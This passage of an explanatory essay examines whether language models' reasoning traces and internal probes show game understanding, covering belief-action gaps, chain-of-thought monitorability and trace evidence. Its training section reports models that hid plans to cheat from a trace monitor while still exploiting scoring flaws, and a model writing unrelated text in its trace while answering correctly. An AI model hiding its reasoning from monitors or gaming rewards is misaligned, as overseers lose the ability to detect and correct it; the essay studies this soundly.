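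Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to predict hidden facts about the game from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. In separate prompts, they asked the models about the same facts. The probes did better on the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' reports did better only on the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

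A model can therefore report a poor estimate even when its internal estimate is good. But the comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models had to report their estimates without examples or written reasoning.

Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple classifier directly on the payoffs and moves in the prompt, to check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves. The classifier predicted the equilibrium with near-chance accuracy, while the probe did much better, so the model had evidently computed something useful. For the opponent's strategy, the classifier did almost as well as the probe. That estimate is little more than the share of rounds in which the opponent chose A, so the probe may have calculated it from the moves.

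The internal estimates were also fragile. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt gave the probability that each type would choose A. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when the probabilities depended on whether a round was red or blue. It stayed low, and in some cases close to chance, when the model had to work out each type's strategy from a payoff table.

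Yet good play did not always require an estimate that a probe could find. When the researchers included the payoffs in all three versions, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94 per cent of the time in the payoff-table version, where the type was hardest to identify with probes. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to the history without first working out the type. If so, failing to find a belief about the opponent's type in the activations or in a trace doesn't prove that a good move was luck.

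The probes' estimates also changed too little in later rounds of the matrix games, though they changed by about the right amount in early rounds. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent chooses A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

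### Pushing the estimate and watching the move

A trained probe also identifies a direction in the model's activations along which the probe's estimate rises or falls. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is choosing. If the model uses the information that the probe estimates, its choice should change as it would if the new estimate were true.

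Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different opponent strategy and compared their choices with those they made when the opponent really had that strategy. In the matrix games, steering moved play towards those choices in about 70 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent expected by chance. In the poker game, the result for gpt-oss was close to 50 per cent. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but the steering direction in that game came from the cruder method used for the secret word.

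The matrix-game result is evidence that the models made some use of these estimates, but the 70 per cent figure does not measure how much. Suppose a model chooses A 40 per cent of the time and would choose it 90 per cent of the time against the target opponent. Steering it to 45 per cent counts as moving towards the target, just as steering it to 90 per cent does.

Weak steering is also hard to interpret, because the model may have made poor use of a good estimate or based its choice on a different representation that the probe's direction only partly captures. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that they could read more from activations than they could control by editing them.

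Sobotka and colleagues count both possibilities as failures to turn beliefs into actions. They define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe can recover just before the choice, whether or not the model uses it. Later parts of the network begin by applying linear operations to the same activations, so the accurate estimate was available to them. This definition is reasonable for measuring wasted information, but it is not what people usually mean by a belief. On Dennett's view, we attribute beliefs because doing so helps to predict behaviour, so an estimate that never affected a model's choices would hardly count as one.

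### How much payoff the models lost

The best evidence for the belief-action gap comes from a comparison that doesn't depend on steering. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the opponent strategy estimated by the probe, then compared its payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response would have raised the payoff in about 95 per cent of the matrix games.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers compared the best response with the probabilities the model gave to A and B. In the example with payoffs of 6 and 2 for A, a model that correctly puts *p* at 0.7 and chooses A with probability 0.99 loses 0.012 points on average. Its play is almost optimal, but it would still count among the 95 per cent.

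The size of the loss is more informative. Llama earned only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the probe's estimate would have gained it 96.2 per cent of the rest. The conclusion also held when considering only the model's most likely action. A rough idea of the opponent's habits was often enough to find a best response, since every *p* above one half leads to A in the example.

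Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated best responses to what the models reported about the opponent when asked. The models would have earned more by playing those responses. This result does not rely on the probe, whose estimate could have been little more than a tally of past moves, which the model itself may never have kept.

Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter "A" rather than a subtle mistake about the opponent. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the probe's estimate, but when B was the best response, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

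Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Similarly, a good prediction in a reasoning trace can affect the next move without making it the right one.

Agreement between reports and moves also has to be compared with chance. In several card, dice and board games, *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested whether models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs. A random action passes this test half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice. Where the actions responded to the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model and 17 points above for a Mistral model, but 4 points below for an OLMo model.

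### Models that reason before they choose

The main experiments by Sobotka and colleagues do not test reasoning traces. In the matrix games, the models had to answer with a single letter, and they reported their beliefs in a separate query. The beliefs a model reported may therefore have played no part in its choice. The experiments show what these models could do without writing any intermediate text before answering.

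An appendix adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, and GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. The two reasoning models generally reported more accurate beliefs, and their estimates got worse more slowly over repeated rounds. They identified the opponent's type more accurately when its strategy depended on the colour of the round than when it did not, probably because the extra strategies gave them more evidence to compare.

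The reasoning models mostly lost the bias toward a particular letter. In Sonnet's traces, Sobotka and colleagues found statements of belief about the opponent's strategy before the choice. This fits the finding that putting such a belief in the prompt reduces the bias, but the researchers did not test whether the bias returned when those statements were removed from the traces.

The appendix compares payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. With two actions available, acting on its own reported belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5 per cent of games. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1 per cent. The gap between reported belief and action therefore nearly disappeared in the simplest games, even without a written trace, but grew again when the games became slightly harder. The appendix does not give the same figures for GPT-5 and Sonnet, which would be the most informative about models that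 write traces.

### Correct rationales and wrong choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement of the knowing-doing gap, the gap between stating the right move and making it. In the experiment, Gemma 2 27B chose among buttons with unknown average rewards. There was no other player, but the model wrote a rationale before every choice.

The prompt told Gemma to use a standard rule called upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule calculates a value for each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often, which encourages the player to explore before settling on a favourite. Gemma had to write out the rule, calculate the values and press the button with the highest value.

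The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its rationales, but after these correct rationales it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). A reader who checked only the calculations would have expected nearly perfect play.

Gemma could compare buttons it had tried, but often failed to try a new one even after calculating that it should. When Schmied and colleagues had every button tried once at the start, Gemma performed nearly as well as the UCB rule. This result is mainly of historical interest, because Gemma 2 is now an old model and its rationales were elicited.

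A model may also reach a conclusion only when asked for it and fail to use it otherwise. In an experiment in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026), a scorekeeper reported whether each choice had earned 1 point or 0, but might have begun to report the opposite of every result. The prompt included one independently verified result, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was lying. In separate prompts, the models judged whether the scorekeeper was lying and predicted which of two new options would earn a point.

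If the scorekeeper is lying, the option it reports as a loser is the winner. But even in games where they had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar, two Qwen 2.5 models chose the option it had reported as the winner more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so more than half the time.

These models answered with one letter, without written reasoning, so the question about the new options may never have led them to consider whether the scorekeeper was honest. Their verdicts may also overstate what they knew. The larger Qwen model caught every liar, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time when nothing in the game had changed, so some of its correct verdicts may reflect a tendency to accuse.

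### Stronger models in longer tasks

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) looked for the same gap in newer models. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, could turn bad at any time, and the model had to infer them from noisy weekly figures. Each week it placed an order and wrote a rationale, and another model recorded which problems the rationale named.

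The researchers compared each model's costs with those of two programs. One ordered up to a fixed target and ignored all signs of trouble. The other used the same weekly figures as the model to estimate the hidden conditions, then simulated the results of different orders. The skill score is

skill = (*C*_simple − *C*_model) / (*C*_simple − *C*_estimating),

where *C* is the total cost. A model that does no better than the simple program scores 0, and one that matches the estimating program scores 1. In one game, these programs spent $9,101 and $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, for a score of 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table shows the results over 50 games.

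| Model | Spells of trouble named | Average delay in weeks | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at naming problems, but the two that named them fastest did worse on average than a program that ignored every symptom. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the models' diagnoses.

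Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main weakness is in acting on what they infer. Their evidence only partly supports this, because naming a problem is much easier than estimating how severe it is and how long it will last. The estimating program had the exact probabilities behind these problems, while the models had only a description in words. The detection figures also don't count false alarms, so a model that reported every problem every week would get a perfect score. Each model also played each game only once.

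The rationales sometimes show where the decision went wrong. In the game with the score of 0.26, Sonnet correctly identified congestion at the port. Later, with no stock left, it declined to order more because 104 units were in transit and another order "would only add to an already oversized pipeline". But those units were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. In another game, DeepSeek made the opposite mistake, responding to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, when customers were buying about 20 a week.

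Sonnet's action matched its rationale. The model identified the congestion but did not work out its consequences, and so treated the delayed units as available. Calling this a gap between knowing and doing hides an error in the reasoning that a careful reader could have found.

### Reading a situation and choosing a move

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) separated these failures more carefully. They mainly tested fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing anything, and used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. For each of 19,663 situations from simulated environments and other tasks, they asked for the next action and, independently, for facts such as what the agent was carrying.

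GPT-6.1 had every tested fact right in 85 per cent of the situations where it chose a wrong action. That share is high because the model had all the facts right in 94 per cent of all situations. It chose correctly more often when it had the facts right (90 per cent of the time) than when it didn't (70 per cent). In three simulators, exact calculation also showed that between 34 and 96 per cent of the "wrong" actions it chose with all the facts right were as good as the official answer, so they were not really errors.

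The researchers also built situations in which the tested facts were enough to determine the action. The model received a log of events and an ordered list of rules, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held.

| Model | Log of events | List of facts only | Log and the model's own answers about the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (fast model) | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
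| GPT-6.1, with reasoning | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

JEV and Qwen could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when they had to do both at once. Giving them their own earlier answers mostly solved the problem.

GPT-6.1, the reasoning model, gained almost nothing from its own answers. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and more often it applied a rule whose condition did not hold. Its main problem was therefore getting the facts wrong rather than failing to use them. This is some evidence that writing a trace helps a model use the facts it has right, although GPT-6.1 differs from the other two models in more than its reasoning.

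### Does a player who knows but does not act understand the game?

The same name covers several different failures in these experiments. Llama's preference for "A" is a habit that interferes with the choice. Sonnet's order rested on a faulty inference. The Qwen models that trusted a known liar may not have used their verdict when choosing. Whether such a player understands the game depends on which of these happened.

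People have similar gaps. In a 2008 experiment by the economists Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, people played 14 unfamiliar games and stated what they expected their opponents to do. Their choices were largely inconsistent with their stated expectations. Few would conclude that these people misunderstood the rules or couldn't compare two payoffs, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model.

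But some failures do count against understanding. If understanding a game means grasping how its parts depend on each other, a player has to see how the right move depends on the other player's likely move. Someone who says that the other player will choose A 70 per cent of the time, but can't work out what this implies for their own choice, can predict the other player without understanding how to play. A player who works out the implication but picks the wrong letter has a better claim to understand the game, even though the mistake counts against how well they play it.

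An experimenter can often tell these players apart by supplying the belief and asking which move is best, or by changing the payoffs while keeping the belief the same, as in the station game. Shadarevian and colleagues used the first method. They told models their opponent's strategy, and leading models almost always found the best response. With the second method, a player who sticks with the old choice when it is no longer the best one has trouble with the game rather than with predicting the opponent.

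Because a model's statements can disagree with its activations, a bad prediction in a trace doesn't establish on its own that the model lacked the information. The model may have had a better estimate that it did not write down. Even when the prediction is good, the reader still has to compare the move with the payoffs. In Cat and Dog, for example, Gemini 3 Pro called the signal risky and sent it anyway.

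## How training and product design shape the text a reader sees

A reader comparing a trace with a move often has only a shortened version of the trace, written by another model. Even the full trace's wording depends partly on how the developer trained the model that produced it. Both facts are relevant to Ihle's argument, which relies on a few lines of text from one company's interface.

### What training rewards

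Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training reinforces any trace that comes before a good answer, whatever its wording. In Ihle's game, a clear paragraph about the other players and a string of private abbreviations would get the same score if both ended in "pond".

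Such a reward does nothing to keep the text in clear English. A trace by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", which is easy to understand but already ungrammatical. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), a researcher at OpenAI lists further drift from readable English among the main threats to relying on traces.

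Rewarding the text itself creates a different problem. Suppose a grader gives a model extra points for considering the other players in its trace. The model can get those points by working out what the other players will choose, or by adding a sentence about them and giving the same answer it would have given anyway. If the grader can't tell these apart, training will reinforce both.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with programming tasks on which a model could cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring. GPT-4o could detect the cheating by reading the trace of a more capable model, because that model often wrote down its plan. When the researchers heavily penalised traces that showed a plan to cheat during training, the model learned to leave the plan out of its trace and still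 cheated much of the time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried since its first reasoning model to avoid grading traces during training. He explains that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in text that nobody grades. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described the readability of traces as fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

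OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that traces did reach the graders. The Anthropic cases below come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own account in May 2026.

| Developer | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Graders saw traces, apparently because the company had no clear policy against it |
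| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | An error exposed less than 0.01% of traces, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's traces |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, and two mini models | Graders scored traces in some training runs |

OpenAI found no clear sign that accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning had made them less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern about the affected models.

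Neither company's list includes GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the models Ihle tested. But a trace can also change without anyone grading it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, suspects that Claude models don't sharply distinguish the trace from the answer, so habits learned from having their answers graded carry over into their traces. Greenblatt, who calls this a guess, thinks it matters more than the accidents and explains much of why Claude models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. If the guess is right, a tidy description of the game in a Claude trace may partly be a habit of writing for a reader.

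### How well models can shape a trace on request

A model might also adjust its trace deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, describes a test of whether 13 reasoning models could do this. The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

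The leading models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. The traces often included a remark that the model was breaking the instruction, but the model kept breaking it, so it had evidently understood what to do. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning both lowered the scores. One OLMo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores only slightly.

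A model that can't keep its trace in lower case when told to is unlikely to be writing the whole trace for an audience. This low control is a reason to doubt that a model like Claude would write about Schelling points to look clever. It doesn't show that the passage influenced the choice of island, since the model might write such passages out of a habit it can't suppress. OpenAI also points out that testing whether a model follows harmless instructions is only a stand-in for testing whether a model with something to hide could hide it.

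Scores later rose. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same length.

One example in OpenAI's system card shows how far this control can go. The models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", but were told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named William Clark, President Reagan's interior secretary, in their traces. Astra's trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, with no hint of how it found the name, but its answer was correct.

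This question required recall, as "An island" mostly does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the necessary steps in unrelated text when it needs a trace to solve a problem. The system card's warning therefore applies most strongly to easy questions, where a trace was already weak evidence.

Astra's traces also became less informative when nobody asked for anything unusual. They were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly so. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a reader would sometimes have learned more from the answer than from the trace.

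OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control increased, but it is fairly confident that its graders did not put significant direct pressure on the traces. Unlike in the earlier models, control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to solve problems without a trace. A model that doesn't need the trace to solve a problem may be freer to write something else there, which could explain why the two rose together.

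### Full traces, summaries and empty fields

Outside readers mostly get traces through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to a model. What the API returns depends on the model and on when the reader sent the prompt.

| Model | What the developer's interface returned |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | The full trace |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full trace, as of October 2025 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 | A summary |
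| Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | An empty field, or a summary on request |
| OpenAI o1-preview | No raw trace |

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026) that R1 was the first major reasoning model whose complete raw trace developers could get through an API. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text for current Claude models. The API returns an encrypted copy, which customers can send back to continue a conversation but can't read. Some Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer, so a requested rationale isn't always available as a substitute.

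A company that shows customers raw traces has to worry about how they look, and will come under pressure to train away anything strange or embarrassing. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid o1-preview's trace mainly to avoid that pressure, and only secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Hiding traces might help keep them honest, but it also prevents most people from checking them. Even professional evaluators can lack access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, compared Astra's traces with GPT-5.5's because it had never been able to see GPT-5.6 Sol's.

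### What Ihle probably saw

Ihle ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet "with thinking" and published the results in mid-October 2025. Anthropic's online documentation that month listed this model among those with a visible thinking process. According to the same documentation, the API returned a summary of the full trace for the Claude 4 models, and a different model wrote the summary. Customers who needed the full text had to contact the sales team.

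So the words in the forum reply may not all be Claude's, which weakens an argument that depends on a single term. If the summarising model read several sentences about finding an answer that everyone would think of, it could have condensed them into "schelling point answer" itself. The first-person style doesn't show who wrote the passage, since summaries of Claude's traces use it too.

This is less likely here because, according to the documentation, the first few lines of the returned text were "more verbose" and gave detailed reasoning, and Ihle's quotation appears to be the start of the trace. Those lines are therefore probably close to what Claude wrote, though Anthropic did not promise they were word for word.

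Ihle most likely received the rest of the trace, after the quoted lines, as a summary. The third premise depends on this unpublished part, because it would contain the step from the description of the game to the answer. Publishing it would have been of limited help, since a summary can leave out a false start, a second candidate or the point at which an island first appeared. Okcu and colleagues cut off the full traces of an open-weight model halfway and made the model answer from there, but this can't be done with a summary of Claude's trace.

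Ihle also wrote that the inspected traces made it clear that "the models" understood the task. The R1 trace could have been the complete text, but the Claude trace was probably an opening passage followed by another model's summary of the rest, so the two were not equally good evidence even if they read alike.

### Computation that leaves no words

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the forthcoming model's design would make less of its thinking visible. The technique is called recurrent depth, or looped transformers.

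An ordinary model sends each token through its layers once, while a looped model sends it through some of them several times before choosing the next token. If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token goes through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers of computation, but the developer has to train and store only 60. The appeal is mainly economic, and Fortune (2026) notes that the method can reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt.

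Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. This does not delete anything from the trace, but the model may need fewer written steps to reach the same answer. The same may be true of a larger model without loops.

Safety researchers were more worried about what might come next. In remarks collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra's traces were much less informative than those of earlier models, but worried that OpenAI could now increase the looping massively. Greenblatt feared that later models would do almost all their reasoning without words.

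The number of loops matters most for the argument from necessity, which holds that a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. Running every layer twice would roughly double Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit on the steps a model can take without writing anything. The model could then calculate for longer before it had to write things down, but it would still have to at some point. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that extra loops on one token presumably stop helping after a while, and that OpenAI has probably set its limit below that point. This fits Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's.

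The limit could fail in a different kind of looped model. When a model processes a new token, it looks up stored results from earlier tokens. In an ordinary model, each layer can use only results from the layers below it, but some looped designs let early layers use results from the last loop. A chain of reasoning could then continue from token to token through these stored results, even if each token had few loops, and the written words could be filler.

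So far, Astra's general ability seems to matter more than its loops. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control, and Korbak said traces reveal less because models have become more intelligent, as Gizmodo reported. The best check would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without.

Whatever the cause, Astra can do far more than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be ones that would take a person about ten times as long. Such a model may therefore not need to write down any steps in Zhang and Sarkar's ring of five players. An experimenter could test this by making the model answer immediately, but OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning.

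## What a reader can infer from a trace

Even when a reader has the full trace and not just a summary, how much it should change their mind depends on how often a model that doesn't understand the game would write the same thing.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio. If *T* is the text and *U* is the claim that the model understands the game, the ratio is

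LR = P(*T* | *U*) / P(*T* | not *U*),

the probability of this text if the model understands the game, divided by its probability if the model does not. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who thought understanding as likely as not and then reads a passage with a ratio of 3 should end with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

The probabilities below are illustrations, not measurements, and the last column is for a reader who began at 50 per cent.

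| What the model writes | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | Reader's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase copied from the prompt | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A technical term that is not in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 67% |
| The correct average payoffs after a change to the game | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

Almost any model will repeat that it is playing a coordination game if the prompt has told it so. The words "schelling point" in a trace are better evidence that the model understands the game, though it could have learned from textbooks to associate the term with coordination games.

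The last row could describe the station game after the payoff for meeting at the north entrance falls to 2. North then earns 0.90 on average and south earns 1.10. A model that guesses has a one-in-two chance of naming the better entrance, so the ratio for that answer can't be higher than 2. The two average payoffs are much harder to guess, so the ratio for stating them correctly can be higher.

A reader can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios of several passages, because the passages may not be independent evidence. For example, "Schelling point" and "focal point" often appear together in textbooks, so a model that has written one is likely to write the other, and the second term adds little evidence that the model understands the game.

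The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. For the third premise of Ihle's argument, it is the probability of Claude's paragraph if the reasoning produced Claude's choice of island, divided by the probability of the paragraph if Claude would have named the same island anyway. If Claude habitually describes a game before answering, the two probabilities are about equal, so the ratio is close to 1.

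The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) reasoned similarly about people in *Verbal Reports as Data*, without the mathematics. If someone who has solved a problem says that they used subgoals, this is hardly conclusive, because they could say so without remembering any. If they immediately describe particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit the other evidence of how they solved it, the report is harder to explain unless they remember using them.

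### One excerpt chosen from many

Suppose a model that understands the game writes a striking passage in half of its traces, and a model that doesn't writes one in 5 per cent. A randomly chosen trace is then 10 times as likely to contain such a passage if the model understands the game. But a reader who reads *n* traces and quotes the best one will find at least one such passage with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the chance that a single trace contains one.

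| Traces searched | Chance of finding one if the model understands | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 2.5 |
| 75 | Nearly 100% | 97.9% | 1.02 |

Each model in Ihle's experiment answered 75 prompts, and Ihle's reply quoted part of one trace. Ihle may not have searched for an impressive trace, but its strength as evidence still depends on what the other traces contained.

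Counting the passages solves most of the problem. If *k* of *n* traces contain one and the traces are independent, the ratio with these numbers is

(0.50/0.05)ᵏ × (0.50/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If five out of ten traces seem to show understanding, the likelihood ratio is about 4,000 in favor of it, while if only one does, the ratio is 0.03, which is strong evidence against it. Quoting only that one trace would have made it look like evidence for understanding. Traces from the same model tend to resemble each other, so both ratios are too extreme, but each is on the correct side of 1.

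### Picking out the steps that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* that people are bad at identifying which steps in a trace the rest of its argument depends on. They used traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B had written for 15 easy school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

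Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four sentences in a trace had affected a later one. They could see how the later sentence would have begun without the sentence that affected it. They chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of the participants agreed on an answer, but only about 40 per cent of these shared answers were right.

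This test was hard, and it measured something slightly different from whether readers can follow a solution. In one question, the model had written that each of a runner's sprints was 60 metres long. The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started by writing what it should find first. The remark affected the order in which the model wrote things, but probably not how it solved the problem. A fact that the solution needed could also count as having no influence if another sentence repeated it.

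Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer instead, though their readers were models. At every step of a mathematical solution, they had the model that wrote it finish the solution 50 times, and recorded how often it reached the original answer. If *V* is the probability of that answer before a step and *Q* is the probability after it, the step's importance is

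*A* = *Q* − *V*.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Two steps in one geometry solution began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible mistake. The first did not change the probability, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. In the main test, only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential, so a judge had to find a few important steps among many that looked much like them.

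Du and colleagues asked four models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the steps in solutions, and scored how well the ratings picked out the consequential ones. The best model scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped much more on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half of the achievable score. On solutions that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, compared with about 0.02 for guessing.

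It may therefore be easier to see where a model went wrong than why it succeeded. Du and colleagues point out that part of this difference could be an artefact, because the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. A step that the solution needs can also score low on their measure. For example, if a model almost always works out the first best response in Zhang and Sarkar's ring of five players, writing that response down barely changes the probability of the final answer, even though every later step depends on it.

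### Right answers with invalid steps

A good move makes the reasoning before it more persuasive, but the reasoning may still be wrong, as it was for the tailor who chose "scalpel" because tailors and surgeons both value precision. It is hard to measure how often good moves follow wrong reasoning when the reasoning is in ordinary language.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained a very small model (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions to problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

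| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so the checker could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. In an example from the paper, the solution has to add the numbers of two kinds of organ in a manatee. One of those numbers is 21, and so is the number of manatees in the marsh, so a model that used the wrong one would still get the right total. A reader of a game trace likewise has to compare its payoffs and its claims about the other player with the prompt, as well as check that the trace is consistent.

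A trace can also help a model without being a valid argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained another copy on solutions in which they had scrambled the first tenth of the sentences. It learned to write scrambled openings too, so none of its traces passed the check. Yet it solved 60.1 per cent of the 23-operation problems, compared with 17.7 per cent for a copy trained to answer without a trace.

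The original model's traces nearly always contained only the calculations that the question required, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. But the solutions it was trained on also left out unnecessary calculations, and the training questions always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same 20-operation problems, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent. The extra steps mostly continued towards the quantity in the original question. The rise is small, so the model could usually leave out what it didn't need, but a reader who had seen only the original questions and their traces could not have detected this habit.

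The researchers warn against extrapolating from such a small model to leading ones. They add that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct answer can come from memory or a familiar association, so researchers should evaluate whether traces are valid and faithful. This is a good reason to read traces from coordination games, where a model can choose "pond" out of habit or through careful reasoning. However, reading alone can establish only whether a trace is valid, not whether it is faithful.

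### People explaining their own choices

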